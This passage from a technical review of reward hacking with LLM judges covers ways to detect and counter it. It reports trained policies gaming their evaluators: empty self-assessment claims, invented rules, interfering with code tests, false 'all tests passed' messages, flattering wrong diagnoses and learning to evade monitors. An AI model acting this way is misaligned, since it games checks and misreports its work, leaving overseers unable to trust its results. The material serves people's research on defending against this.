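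But a judge's strictness may not stay constant as the answers change. Late in the science run, every answer reached the length limit, and a reference judge that penalizes long or unfinished answers would have given lower scores for that reason alone. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol can't rule out errors that change with the policy. In this case the decline appears to have been real, because the answers were largely repeated headers and placeholder lists.

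The opposite problem arises when the cue also fools the reference judge. Suppose that a self-assessment claim adds b₁ points to the training judge's score and b₂ points to the reference judge's. If the share of answers with the claim rises by Δp and real quality changes by Δq, then

change in training score = Δq + b₁Δp

change in reference score = Δq + b₂Δp

change in gap = (b₁ − b₂)Δp

Suppose real quality falls by half a point while the claim spreads from no answers to all of them. If the claim adds 1 point to the training judge's score and 0.8 to the reference judge's, the training score rises by 0.5 and the reference score by 0.3. The gap widens by only 0.2, so a developer would think a second judge had confirmed the improvement. If the two judges have the same bias, the gap doesn't change. The share of criteria that only the training judge accepts has the same weakness, since it leaves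 out every criterion that both judges wrongly accept.

The reference score of the Llama policy that invented platform rules rose as its answers got worse. Choosing a reference judge from another family reduces the risk that it rewards the same tricks, but does not eliminate it, because GPT-4.1 also rewarded that policy's tricks. For problems with a checkable answer, a false-positive rate above the judge's own error rate gives a warning without a second judge, as in Zhou's arithmetic test.

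For open-ended answers, a developer still needs people to read a sample. Wang and colleagues did this to check the ordinary judge in CHERRL, their training environment with added biases. They graded answers from 24 randomly chosen steps, and their grades differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. People reading such a sample can easily spot an invented platform rule, but probably not a phrase that raises the score by a few hundredths of a point.

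### Comparing early and late answers

A second judge can show when a policy starts to earn undeserved credit, but it doesn't identify the cue. Wang and colleagues built an agent that tries to find both the cue and the training step at which the policy started using it. The agent is a language model with tools for reading the training log and running analyses. It sees only step numbers, prompts, answers, total scores and rubrics, so it can't tell how much of a score came from the added bonus.

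The agent compares answers from early and late in training and guesses at a habit that might be earning reward. It then counts how often the habit appears at different steps, narrows the period in which it spread, and reads high-scoring answers from that period. If the evidence supports the guess, the agent reports an onset step. Otherwise it ends without an alert.

The table compares its estimates with the onset steps that Wang and colleagues calculated from the hidden bonus. The last column gives the results of a simpler monitor that used the same underlying model, Qwen3.5-Plus. This monitor read three answers from each of 16 evenly spaced steps, along with the policy's reasoning, and judged each step separately.

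| Training run | Calculated onset | Agent | Single-step monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 | 482 | 332 |
| Instructions, particular words | 116 | 132 | 169 |
| Instructions, fixed layout | 301 | 383 | 283 |
| Medical, particular words | 91 | 86 | Missed |
| Medical, polite tone | 68 | 75 | Missed |
| Medical, self-praise | 460 | 454 | Missed |
| Total distance | | 120 | 217 over three runs |

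The agent missed none of the six runs. The fixed layout accounted for 82 of its 120 steps of error, but that habit spread so gradually that reasonable thresholds put the onset anywhere from step 301 to step 443. A second version of the monitor, which also saw the scores, missed the same three runs as the first and was off by a total of 300 steps on the others.

Many learned cues look normal in a single answer, so it is important to compare early and late answers. In one medical run, the policy had learned to end with phrases such as "feel free." One such ending is ordinary politeness, but it becomes suspicious when the phrase is rare at step 50 and routine at step 150, especially among high-scoring answers. The monitor missed three runs, all involving medical questions, where reassurance and offers of further help are common anyway.

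Access to the whole log may matter more for noticing a cue than the agent's special tools do. Wang and colleagues gave the same logs to Claude Code, a general coding agent, running on each of four models. All four versions found reward hacking in every run, but they dated it less accurately than the specialized agent. Their total distances ranged from 198 steps, with Qwen3.5-Plus, to 420, compared with 120 for the specialized agent.

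Looking at only the first and last steps is not enough to tell when a cue appeared. An early version of the agent, which used another model, did this in the run that rewarded particular words. It recognized the habit but put the onset at step 631, the end of the log, instead of step 116.

The method costs about five cents per run, but it has important limits. The agent worked on finished logs, so it could compare early answers with later ones in which the cue was already widespread. A developer who ran it at step 100 would not have those later answers. Each run also contained only one cue, with a large bonus. The agent sometimes gave the wrong cause. In the medical run where the cue was particular words, it blamed increasing answer length, although it cited "feel free" as evidence. Another version of the agent, built on a different model, attributed the medical self-praise to a formatting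 template.

Monitors that read single answers can work during training. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes one that rates from 0 to 10 how strongly an answer manipulates its evaluation. The monitor is instructed to focus on what the answer does rather than what it claims to do. This should help with false claims of completeness, which the monitor can compare with the rest of the answer, but it helps less with a polite closing, which contains no claim to check.

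### Deleting the suspected sentence

A developer who suspects a particular sentence can delete it and measure how much the score changes. This deletion test changes the answer but not the judge's instructions, unlike the regrading of compliance claims described earlier.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to three reward models that output only a number. For each pair of answers, a language model suggested habits that might explain why one scored higher. The method then removed each habit from the higher-scoring answer and added it to the lower-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. A suggestion passed if the higher-scoring answer's score fell and the other's rose.

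GPT-4o's suggestions passed both tests 35–38% of the time, depending on the reward model. He et al. then trained smaller models on the test results, and the best of these reached 41–48%. On one reward model, 65% of the best model's suggestions passed when added and 59% when removed, but only 48% passed both tests. Some of these may have passed by luck. If any change in the right direction counted, an edit that moved both scores at random would pass both tests about a quarter of the time.

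A plausible explanation of a high score needs to be tested against a control. Deleting the sentence suspected of raising the score also shortens the answer and may make its ending abrupt, so a suitable control deletes a neutral sentence of similar length from a similar position. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, used a similar control when they gave judges false notes about the work under review. A note that named a source but asserted nothing had about the same effect as a placebo of equal length, which suggests that the effect of the false notes came from what they asserted.

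The revision-only control in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* doesn't isolate the effect of a prior score. The prompt with the score also contained an attempt number, which the control lacked, so the attempt number could have contributed to any difference between the two conditions.

In a hypothetical example, a high-scoring answer ends with "This response fully meets every requirement," and a low-scoring answer to the same prompt has no such claim. A judge that samples its reasoning scores each answer 20 times.

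| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| High-scoring answer, unchanged | 7.4 |
| Claim deleted | 6.8 |
| Neutral sentence deleted, claim kept | 7.3 |
| Low-scoring answer, unchanged | 5.9 |
| Claim added | 6.4 |
| Neutral sentence added | 6.0 |

Deleting the claim lowers the score by 0.6, but deleting a neutral sentence lowers it by 0.1, so about 0.5 is due to the claim. Adding the claim to the other answer gives a similar estimate, 0.4. If single scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, then with 20 scorings of each version the standard error of each estimate is 0.5 × √(2/20) = 0.16, so both effects are probably real. An effect of 0.1 would need about 200 scorings of each version to be twice its standard error. A developer would spread these scorings over many answers, which would also show whether the effect depends on the question.

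The edits need checking. *DynaCF* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in reward models, requires an edited answer to differ from the original but share at least 55% of its tokens. In structured domains, the edited answer must also keep every number. This rule protects equations and test cases, but it would also prevent deleting an anchor such as "Score: 9/10."

Deletion works best for cues confined to a sentence or two. An assertive tone runs through a whole answer, so removing it means rewriting the answer, which may change the content. Zhou's convincing wrong solutions are even harder to test this way, because the persuasive part is the solution itself.

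Testing one cue at a time can also mislead. If an answer contains both an invented rule and praise for following it, and either is enough to earn a 9, deleting just one leaves the score at 9, so neither appears to affect the score. The effect shows only when both are deleted. Even a clear drop in the score doesn't show that the policy learned the cue in training.

### Whether the judge mentions the cue

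Reading a judge's reasoning is an easy way to look for cues, but the reasoning often omits the ones that influenced the judge's choice. Marioriyad and colleagues tested six judges with made-up labels for an answer's author or date. Across all the judges and labels, swapping the labels shifted choices by an average of 18 points on factual questions and 23 points on stories. The explanations mentioned the labels only 10% of the time on factual questions and 2% of the time on stories.

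A judge's mention of a cue is not good evidence that the cue influenced it either. On factual questions, Qwen3 235B mentioned the author's stated ethnicity in 46% of its explanations, but the ethnicity labels shifted its choices by only 3 points. Labels describing a story's author as educated or uneducated shifted its choices by 74 points, and it mentioned them 13% of the time. As in the earlier version of the experiment, though, these judges gave their reasons only after the verdict.

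Some biases appear in a judge's stated reasoning. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) reports that judges explicitly credited answers for their citations, even when the citations were fake. But when judges favored an answer because the prompt called it refined, their stated reasoning did not show this.

Brown and colleagues found more visible traces in judges that investigate before deciding. Their judges could run code or query databases to assess whether an AI agent had completed a task. The researchers recorded each judge's verdict without a cue, then added a false note that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion. The note overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the dataset.

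A developer could look for conflicts between a judge's findings and its verdict. In one case, the task was to move 200 rows of data into a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived, but failed the work because a supposed expert had failed it in a note. In 67% of one Claude judge's harmful reversals and 75% of the other's, the judge stated the right conclusion and then deferred to the expert note.

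The reasoning of the two open-weight judges was harder to interpret. Some of their reversals also came from deference, but in others the judge invented supporting evidence or stopped investigating at the first sign that the note was right. In those cases the reasoning may agree with the verdict, so looking for a conflict between the two would not reveal the problem. The length of the investigation isn't a reliable sign of a reversal either, because longer investigations went with more reversals for the Claude judges and fewer for the open-weight ones.

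Two features of the experiment limit what it implies for trained policies. A language model classified the reversals by comparing each one with the same judge's run without the note, but a developer who doesn't yet suspect a cue has no run without it to compare. The note also usually appeared in the judge's instructions, where a policy can't write. It had about half the effect when Brown and colleagues placed it in the record of the agent's work instead.

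Changes in an explanation's wording are also an unreliable sign that a cue changed the verdict. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, misleading labels changed most of the wording even when the verdict stayed the same. When the researchers padded a summary or made it more assertive, 48–70% of the criteria judges' explanations echoed the change, although the verdicts changed much less. Searching for such echoes would therefore flag many judgments that the cue hadn't changed.

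The judge's reasoning is more useful for suggesting what to delete. When gpt-oss-120b praised the Llama policy's refusal in almost the same words the policy had used, the overlap suggested a sentence to test. A program could search for such copying across thousands of judgments, but it would also find many cases where the judge had repeated an accurate summary.

### False alarms from honest answers

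Good answers often include statements about themselves, such as that a dose is uncertain, that a total was checked by a second method, or that the answer covers taxes but not pensions. These statements help the reader, but they resemble the self-assessment claims that a policy might learn to add. The edits in *DynaCF* remove summaries along with repetition and filler, so a reward model that values a useful summary could appear to rely on a shortcut.

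Even a fairly accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when the cue is rare. Suppose that out of 10,000 answers, 100 contain an empty claim and 2,000 contain an honest statement of the same kind. A detector that catches 90% of the empty claims and wrongly flags 5% of the honest statements raises 90 correct alarms and 100 false ones. If empty claims later spread to 5,000 answers and the number of honest statements stays the same, the detector raises 4,500 correct alarms and still 100 false ones. Its alarms are therefore least reliable early in training, when a warning would be most useful.

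The CHERRL agent's false alarm rate is unknown. Wang and colleagues tested it only on the six runs in which reward hacking occurred, so a detector that always raised an alert would also have missed none. They could have tested for false alarms on the two runs in which the policy never found the bonus.

People can agree on whether a cue is visible. Five of the CHERRL researchers independently labeled self-praise in 120 answers as absent, weak or dominant, without knowing the training step. All five agreed on 85 answers, and nearly all the disagreements were between neighboring labels. The labels recorded only how prominent the self-praise was, so they don't show that it was dishonest, since an answer may deserve the praise it gives itself.

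Adding the same claim to an answer where it is true and to one where it is false tests whether the judge checks the claim. This is a better test than deleting the claim and comparing scores, because an honest summary can raise a score for good reason, for example by helping the judge find a relevant passage. Suppose the claim is "This answer lists all five side effects." If it adds half a point to an answer that lists five and nothing to one that lists three, the judge is checking it, and the policy gains nothing by making it falsely. If it adds half a point to both, the policy can earn that half point without listing the missing side effects.

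## Which countermeasures lower the inflated scores

A developer who finds that a judge gives undeserved credit can change the judge, the training run, or the formula that turns verdicts into a reward. Any change needs testing on a policy in training, because the policy can learn to produce something else that the judge overrates.

### Hiding criteria at random

Yang and colleagues, who tracked reward hacking with two judges, also proposed a remedy called Rubric Dropout. At each training step, it leaves a random share of each rubric's criteria out of the reward but keeps at least three. All answers to a prompt are scored on the same subset, so the comparison stays fair. The judge still marks the whole rubric in one call, so the method needs no extra judging.

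Hiding criteria adds noise to the scores but doesn't change which answers lead on average. The noise is greatest for answers that lead because of a single criterion. Suppose each criterion has a 50% chance of being hidden. One answer leads its group by four points on one criterion, and another leads by one point on each of four criteria. Both lead by two points on average, but the first answer's lead is either zero or four, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second's has a standard deviation of 1. Noise slows learning, so a trick that exploits one criterion should spread more slowly than a broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

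The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter policy, averaged over steps 400–600. "Overclaimed" is the share of criteria that the training judge accepted and the reference judge rejected.

| Criteria hidden | Medical, reference score | Medical, overclaimed | Science, reference score | Science, overclaimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 40.4% | 50.4 | 37.3% |
| About 30% | 29.2 | 38.9% | 56.8 | 29.8% |
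| About 50% | 30.1 | 37.2% | 57.4 | 29.5% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On science questions, the reference score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria hidden, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Hiding 60% of the medical criteria did slightly worse than hiding none.

Nearly every result comes from a single run. The one exception is the 4-billion-parameter policy on medical questions with half the criteria hidden, which got a reference score of 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in another. Without dropout, it scored 23.2. The small medical gains could therefore be chance, though the seven-point gain on science is less likely to be.

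Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words, so a trick can still raise the score through a near-duplicate of a hidden criterion. If three criteria state the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being hidden, all three are hidden together only an eighth of the time. A variant called Block Dropout hides similar criteria as a group. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout, but the 2.8 comes from a comparison with the weak second run.

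Dropout may do little against self-assessment claims. A claim such as "This response fully meets every requirement" could make a judge slightly more generous on every criterion, so the reward would rise whichever criteria were hidden. The training algorithm would treat that rise as a broad improvement.

### Making criteria count together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to scoring criteria one by one and adding up the results. Under a weighted sum, an answer that misses the most important decision can make up the lost points by meeting easy, less important criteria. Given the message "My baby has a fever," a policy trained this way wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both criteria physicians had written for the case. One was that the answer shouldn't bury the referral to a doctor in other text.

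The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria in each checklist into two to five groups before training. An answer earns a group's combined weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a failure condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit whatever else the answer contains. A language model sorts the criteria once, and the training algorithm stays the same.

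The researchers first checked what each reward would encourage. They edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analyzing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

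A paraphrase with the same meaning changed each reward by about one point, so changes of that size are weak evidence of a real effect. ProRubric penalized the needless test, but an answer that omitted a key recommendation could still make up the lost points by naming one more item.

They then trained 4-billion-parameter policies and had DeepSeek-V4-Pro score them on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage uses detailed criteria like those in training, while appropriateness uses physicians' criteria that were not used in training.

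| Medical policy | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same checklist, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

In medicine, ProRubric recovered about 11 of the 28 points of appropriateness that ordinary training lost. Having the judge read the unchanged checklist and give one overall score worked equally well, so the grouping may not matter much there. The grouping mattered more in science, where ProRubric recovered 7.5 points and the simpler alternatives recovered at most 3.2. Shorter answers barely helped.

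A policy trained only to imitate example answers from the same dataset, without reinforcement learning, scored 66.3 on appropriateness. For medical advice, the best remedy in this study was therefore to skip optimization against the judge. However, at 8 billion parameters, imitation lowered accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions by 12 points.

Grouping could help or hurt against a persuasive cue, because it gives a policy fewer verdicts to exploit but makes each one worth more. With two to five groups of equal weight, misleading the judge once earns between a fifth and a half of the full reward.

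### Repairing the rubric before training

Another option is to look for a rubric's gaps before the policy does. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, built a system that repeats four steps for each prompt:

1. An attacking model writes a bad answer that is meant to meet every criterion.
2. One judge checks that the answer gets full marks, and another confirms that it has a serious flaw.
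3. A third model revises the rubric to catch the flaw.
4. The system keeps the revision if the bad answer loses points and a reviewing model approves the new criteria.

For example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France might check only that the answer is Paris. An answer that places Paris in Asia would get full marks until the repair adds a check for other factual errors. The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops after three rounds without an accepted change.

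On nine sets of answer pairs, the repaired rubrics were 77.1% accurate at identifying the better answer, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written directly from the prompt and 74.0% for the best competing method. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible flaws instead of writing out a full bad answer. The number of criteria hardly grew, so the gain came from better criteria rather than more of them.

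The researchers also used the rubrics to train three policies, which came first on 13 of 15 measures. This is weaker evidence about reward hacking because they compared the policies' benchmark scores but didn't track whether training and reference scores diverged. The benchmark judge was GPT-4.1, which had rewarded the Llama policy's invented requirements, and some margins were tiny, such as 42.4 against 42.2 for one length-adjusted win rate. Repairing a rubric takes many model calls but happens only once, before training starts.

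### Training the judge on known cues

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that judges often accepted answers with no content, even when given a reference solution. The researchers took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labeled these sentences as incorrect answers and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The resulting judges, called Master-RMs, accepted almost none of the empty answers in tests on five datasets. A judge trained only on the ordinary examples accepted about 11% of some kinds of empty answers on one dataset. The 7B Master-RM also agreed closely with human graders (a kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement).

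The test phrases did not appear in the training data, so the judges learned more than a list of phrases. But the training examples and the tests both used text that opens an answer. Zhao and colleagues left it to future work to study cues at the end of an answer, where self-assessment claims often appear.

Hongli Zhou and colleagues covered twelve kinds of bias in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*. They created most of their training examples by having GPT-4o write plausible wrong answers that contained a chosen cue, such as a confident tone or an impressive citation. They first trained a 7B Qwen judge to imitate GPT-4o's reasoning on a few of these examples, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for picking the better answer. The last column of the table below gives the share of correct verdicts that became wrong when they added a cue.

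| Judge | Accuracy without the cue | Accuracy with the cue | Correct verdicts overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.8% | 61.4% | 26.9% |
| Ordinary training | 73.1% | 64.9% | 20.7% |
| Training with cues | 72.1% | 77.4% | 10.8% |

In the last row, the judge was more accurate when the cue was present, which is worrying because a judge that ignored the cue should do about equally well with and without it. The cue favored the worse answer in most of the tests and most of the training examples, so the judge had probably learned to count the cue against an answer. If so, a policy trained with this judge could learn to leave out honest citations and justified confidence. Training on pairs in which the better answer also carries the cue might prevent this.

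The new training also produced lower agreement with the correct labels than ordinary training did, at 49.7% versus 53.4% on JudgeBench and 59.3% versus 61.8% on RM-Bench. Both this study and the main Master-RM tests used fixed answers, so neither shows what a policy would try next.

### Updating the reward during training

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes methods that keep updating the judge as the policy changes. It also warns that the judge and policy may settle into a new form of reward hacking that is harder to detect. Shan and Shao list similar risks for rubrics that change during training, including feedback loops and criteria that drift from their original purpose.

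In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) retrained a reward model on the bad behaviors they had found in a policy. A policy trained with the new version still learned to exploit it. This reward model outputs only a number, so a reasoning judge might respond differently to retraining.

Their own method, Dynalize, leaves the reward model unchanged and subtracts penalties from its score. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers with their scores, looks for patterns that seem to raise the score, and can add one penalty. A smaller judge then checks every answer against the current list and subtracts half a point for each match. The system drops a penalty once the policy stops triggering it.

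Baldo and colleagues tried this on counseling replies and short stories, using separate benchmarks to measure quality. "Late average" covers steps 150–200.

| Training reward | Counseling, peak | Counseling, late average | Stories, peak | Stories, late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

Without penalties, about 60% of counseling replies eventually began with "Okay," and almost every story contained the word "galactic." The penalties work partly because the model that writes them receives many answers at once. The method requires an extra judge call for every training answer, and it can penalize a habit only after the habit is common enough to appear in a sample.

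### Monitoring the policy

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Aria Wong, Joshua Engels and Neel Nanda tested monitors that look for reward hacking in general. They trained Qwen3-4B in three settings, each with a known loophole. The policy could interfere with the tests that checked its code, agree with a patient's wrong diagnosis, or fill a biography with invented facts. The monitors were either language models that read the answers or probes, small classifiers that read the policy's internal activations.

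Penalizing flagged answers alone did not work well. In the coding setting, most of the ten runs in each condition still ended in reward hacking, and the policies learned to evade the monitors. When a language model served as the monitor, 29% of the policy's exploits included an explanation after the code, compared with 5% in unmonitored runs. A few exploits printed a message that all tests had passed, but none did so in unmonitored runs.

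This is some of the best evidence that policies can learn to make self-assessment claims without a planted bonus, but it doesn't show that the claims had much effect on the monitor. Such features correlated very weakly with the monitor's mistakes, at about −0.03 or −0.04.

A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it would work. Simulated monitors that made random mistakes did better than real monitors that were at least as accurate, because a policy can't learn to exploit random mistakes. The policies' evasions also carried over to other monitors. The language-model monitor used in training lost 43% of its accuracy on the exploits, and three others that the policy had never faced lost 30–34%.

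Reasoning made one monitor, Qwen3 235B, more accurate by the end of training and another, GLM 5.1, less accurate. With reasoning on, GLM 5.1 seemed more easily misled by comments that justified the exploit. More capable monitors generally stayed more accurate.

Three changes worked well together: using a stronger language model as the monitor, flagging more answers, and replacing some hard problems with easier ones. In the medical setting, this combination cut reward hacking by 23 points, to the level of a policy trained without the loophole, and did not hurt performance. In the biography setting, it cut reward hacking by 86 points and fully suppressed it. Easier problems helped even without a monitor. On the easiest coding set, 60% of runs ended in reward hacking, compared with all runs on the hardest set. One likely reason is that the policy found more legitimate solutions for training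 to reinforce.

Heavier penalties suppressed reward hacking more but encouraged more evasion. Under the heaviest penalty, 40% of runs ended up producing mostly wrong answers. Dropping flagged answers from training instead of penalizing them kept policies from changing their activations to evade a probe, but the policies still exploited mistakes the probe had made from the start.

The researchers knew about these loopholes in advance and used examples from each setting to decide how suspicious an answer had to be before the monitor flagged it. A developer facing an unknown cue would have neither that knowledge nor those examples.

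*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tests debate, in which two copies of the policy argue before a weaker judge that doesn't change during training. An opponent has a reason to point out a false claim that the judge might miss. The experiment used questions with known answers, so it doesn't show whether debate helps with essays.

### How the remedies compare

The table adds the remedies from earlier sections. Its last column is partly an inference, since few of the experiments isolated self-assessment claims.

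| Remedy | Tested on a policy in training? | Main cost | Likely effect on an empty self-assessment claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning the judge | Yes, and it failed against invented rules | Almost none | Unreliable |
| Locked evidence | No | Longer judgments, more ties | Probably strong |
| Requiring quotations | Only to regrade finished answers | Longer judgments | Strong |
| Commit-first judging | Partly: hiding the answer worked on arithmetic | The judge has to solve each problem | Strong if a program compares the answers |
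| Warm start by distillation | Yes | A teacher model that sees the rubric | Made claims rare in one experiment |
| Panel of judges | Yes, and the policy learned to fool the panel | Several judge calls per answer | Weak if the judges share the bias |
| Rubric Dropout | Yes | None | Weak if the claim affects many criteria |
| ProRubric | Yes | One rewrite per rubric | Depends on the judge |
| Rubric Armor | Yes, but only by comparing benchmark scores | Many model calls per rubric | Weak unless the attacker tries such claims |
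| Training the judge on cues | No | Retraining, some lost accuracy | Strong for familiar cues, but may punish honest ones |
| Evolving penalties | Yes | An extra judge call per answer | Strong once the claim is common |
| Monitors | Yes | An extra model check per answer | Mixed |

The remedies most likely to work on empty claims have been tested least in training. Locked evidence and required quotations both make the judge find support in the answer before giving credit, but none of these studies used either as a training reward. If one were used that way, a policy might learn to write passages that are easy to quote but add little. Changes to how criteria are chosen or combined have been tested in training, but they don't affect whether the judge accepts a false claim.

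Some of these remedies should work well together. For example, a judge could quote evidence for each criterion while Rubric Dropout varies which criteria count. This would address both false claims and tricks that target a single criterion, but it would make judgments longer.

### What a judge can fix in advance for essays and advice

An essay has no single correct answer to match, so a commit-first judge would have to commit to something else before reading it.

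The simplest choice is a list of criteria, and *Rubric Armor* shows that carefully written criteria help a judge pick the better answer. On conversational questions, its repaired rubrics raised accuracy from 64.4% to 68.5% on one set and from 74.7% to 78.7% on another. But the policies in the dropout and ProRubric experiments trained on criteria fixed in advance and still learned to exploit them. Fixing the criteria keeps an answer from changing the standard, but the answer can still mislead the judge about whether it meets them.

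A judge could instead specify the content it expects. A sentence that only mentions dosing can easily satisfy "Explains the safe dose", but a criterion that gives the correct maximum dose leaves much less room for a generous reading. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* offers indirect evidence that this helps. In medicine, naming a checklist item without analyzing it earned 32% as much reward as adding real but unrequested content. In science, where the criteria asked for specific derivations, naming an item earned nothing. Science policies still became less appropriate during training, by 11 points compared with 29 in medicine, because they added correct but unrequested material.

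The content a judge expects can also be wrong. A policy could then copy a wrong dose, much as the programs in Gozel's experiments copied the judge's faulty solution. Good advice also often takes several forms, so a judge that expects one treatment plan may mark down an equally good alternative.

A correct reference isn't enough if the judge doesn't compare it carefully with the answer. The judges that Zhao and colleagues tested were given the correct solution and still accepted empty answers. For essays, a developer could narrow the comparison by having the judge list a few required facts, hiding the rest of the answer, and asking about one fact at a time. A program could check any numbers or names. This would remove most opportunities for self-praise to influence the verdict, but the judge would no longer assess style, structure or tone.

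None of these studies trained policies on open-ended tasks to compare judges that write down the expected content before reading each answer with judges that write it down after.

A judge that commits to criteria for one answer at a time would still miss some problems. Even if it wrote excellent criteria for a short story, it would have no reason to forbid the word "galactic," because the word is a fault only when nearly every story uses it. A developer therefore also has to compare answers across prompts.
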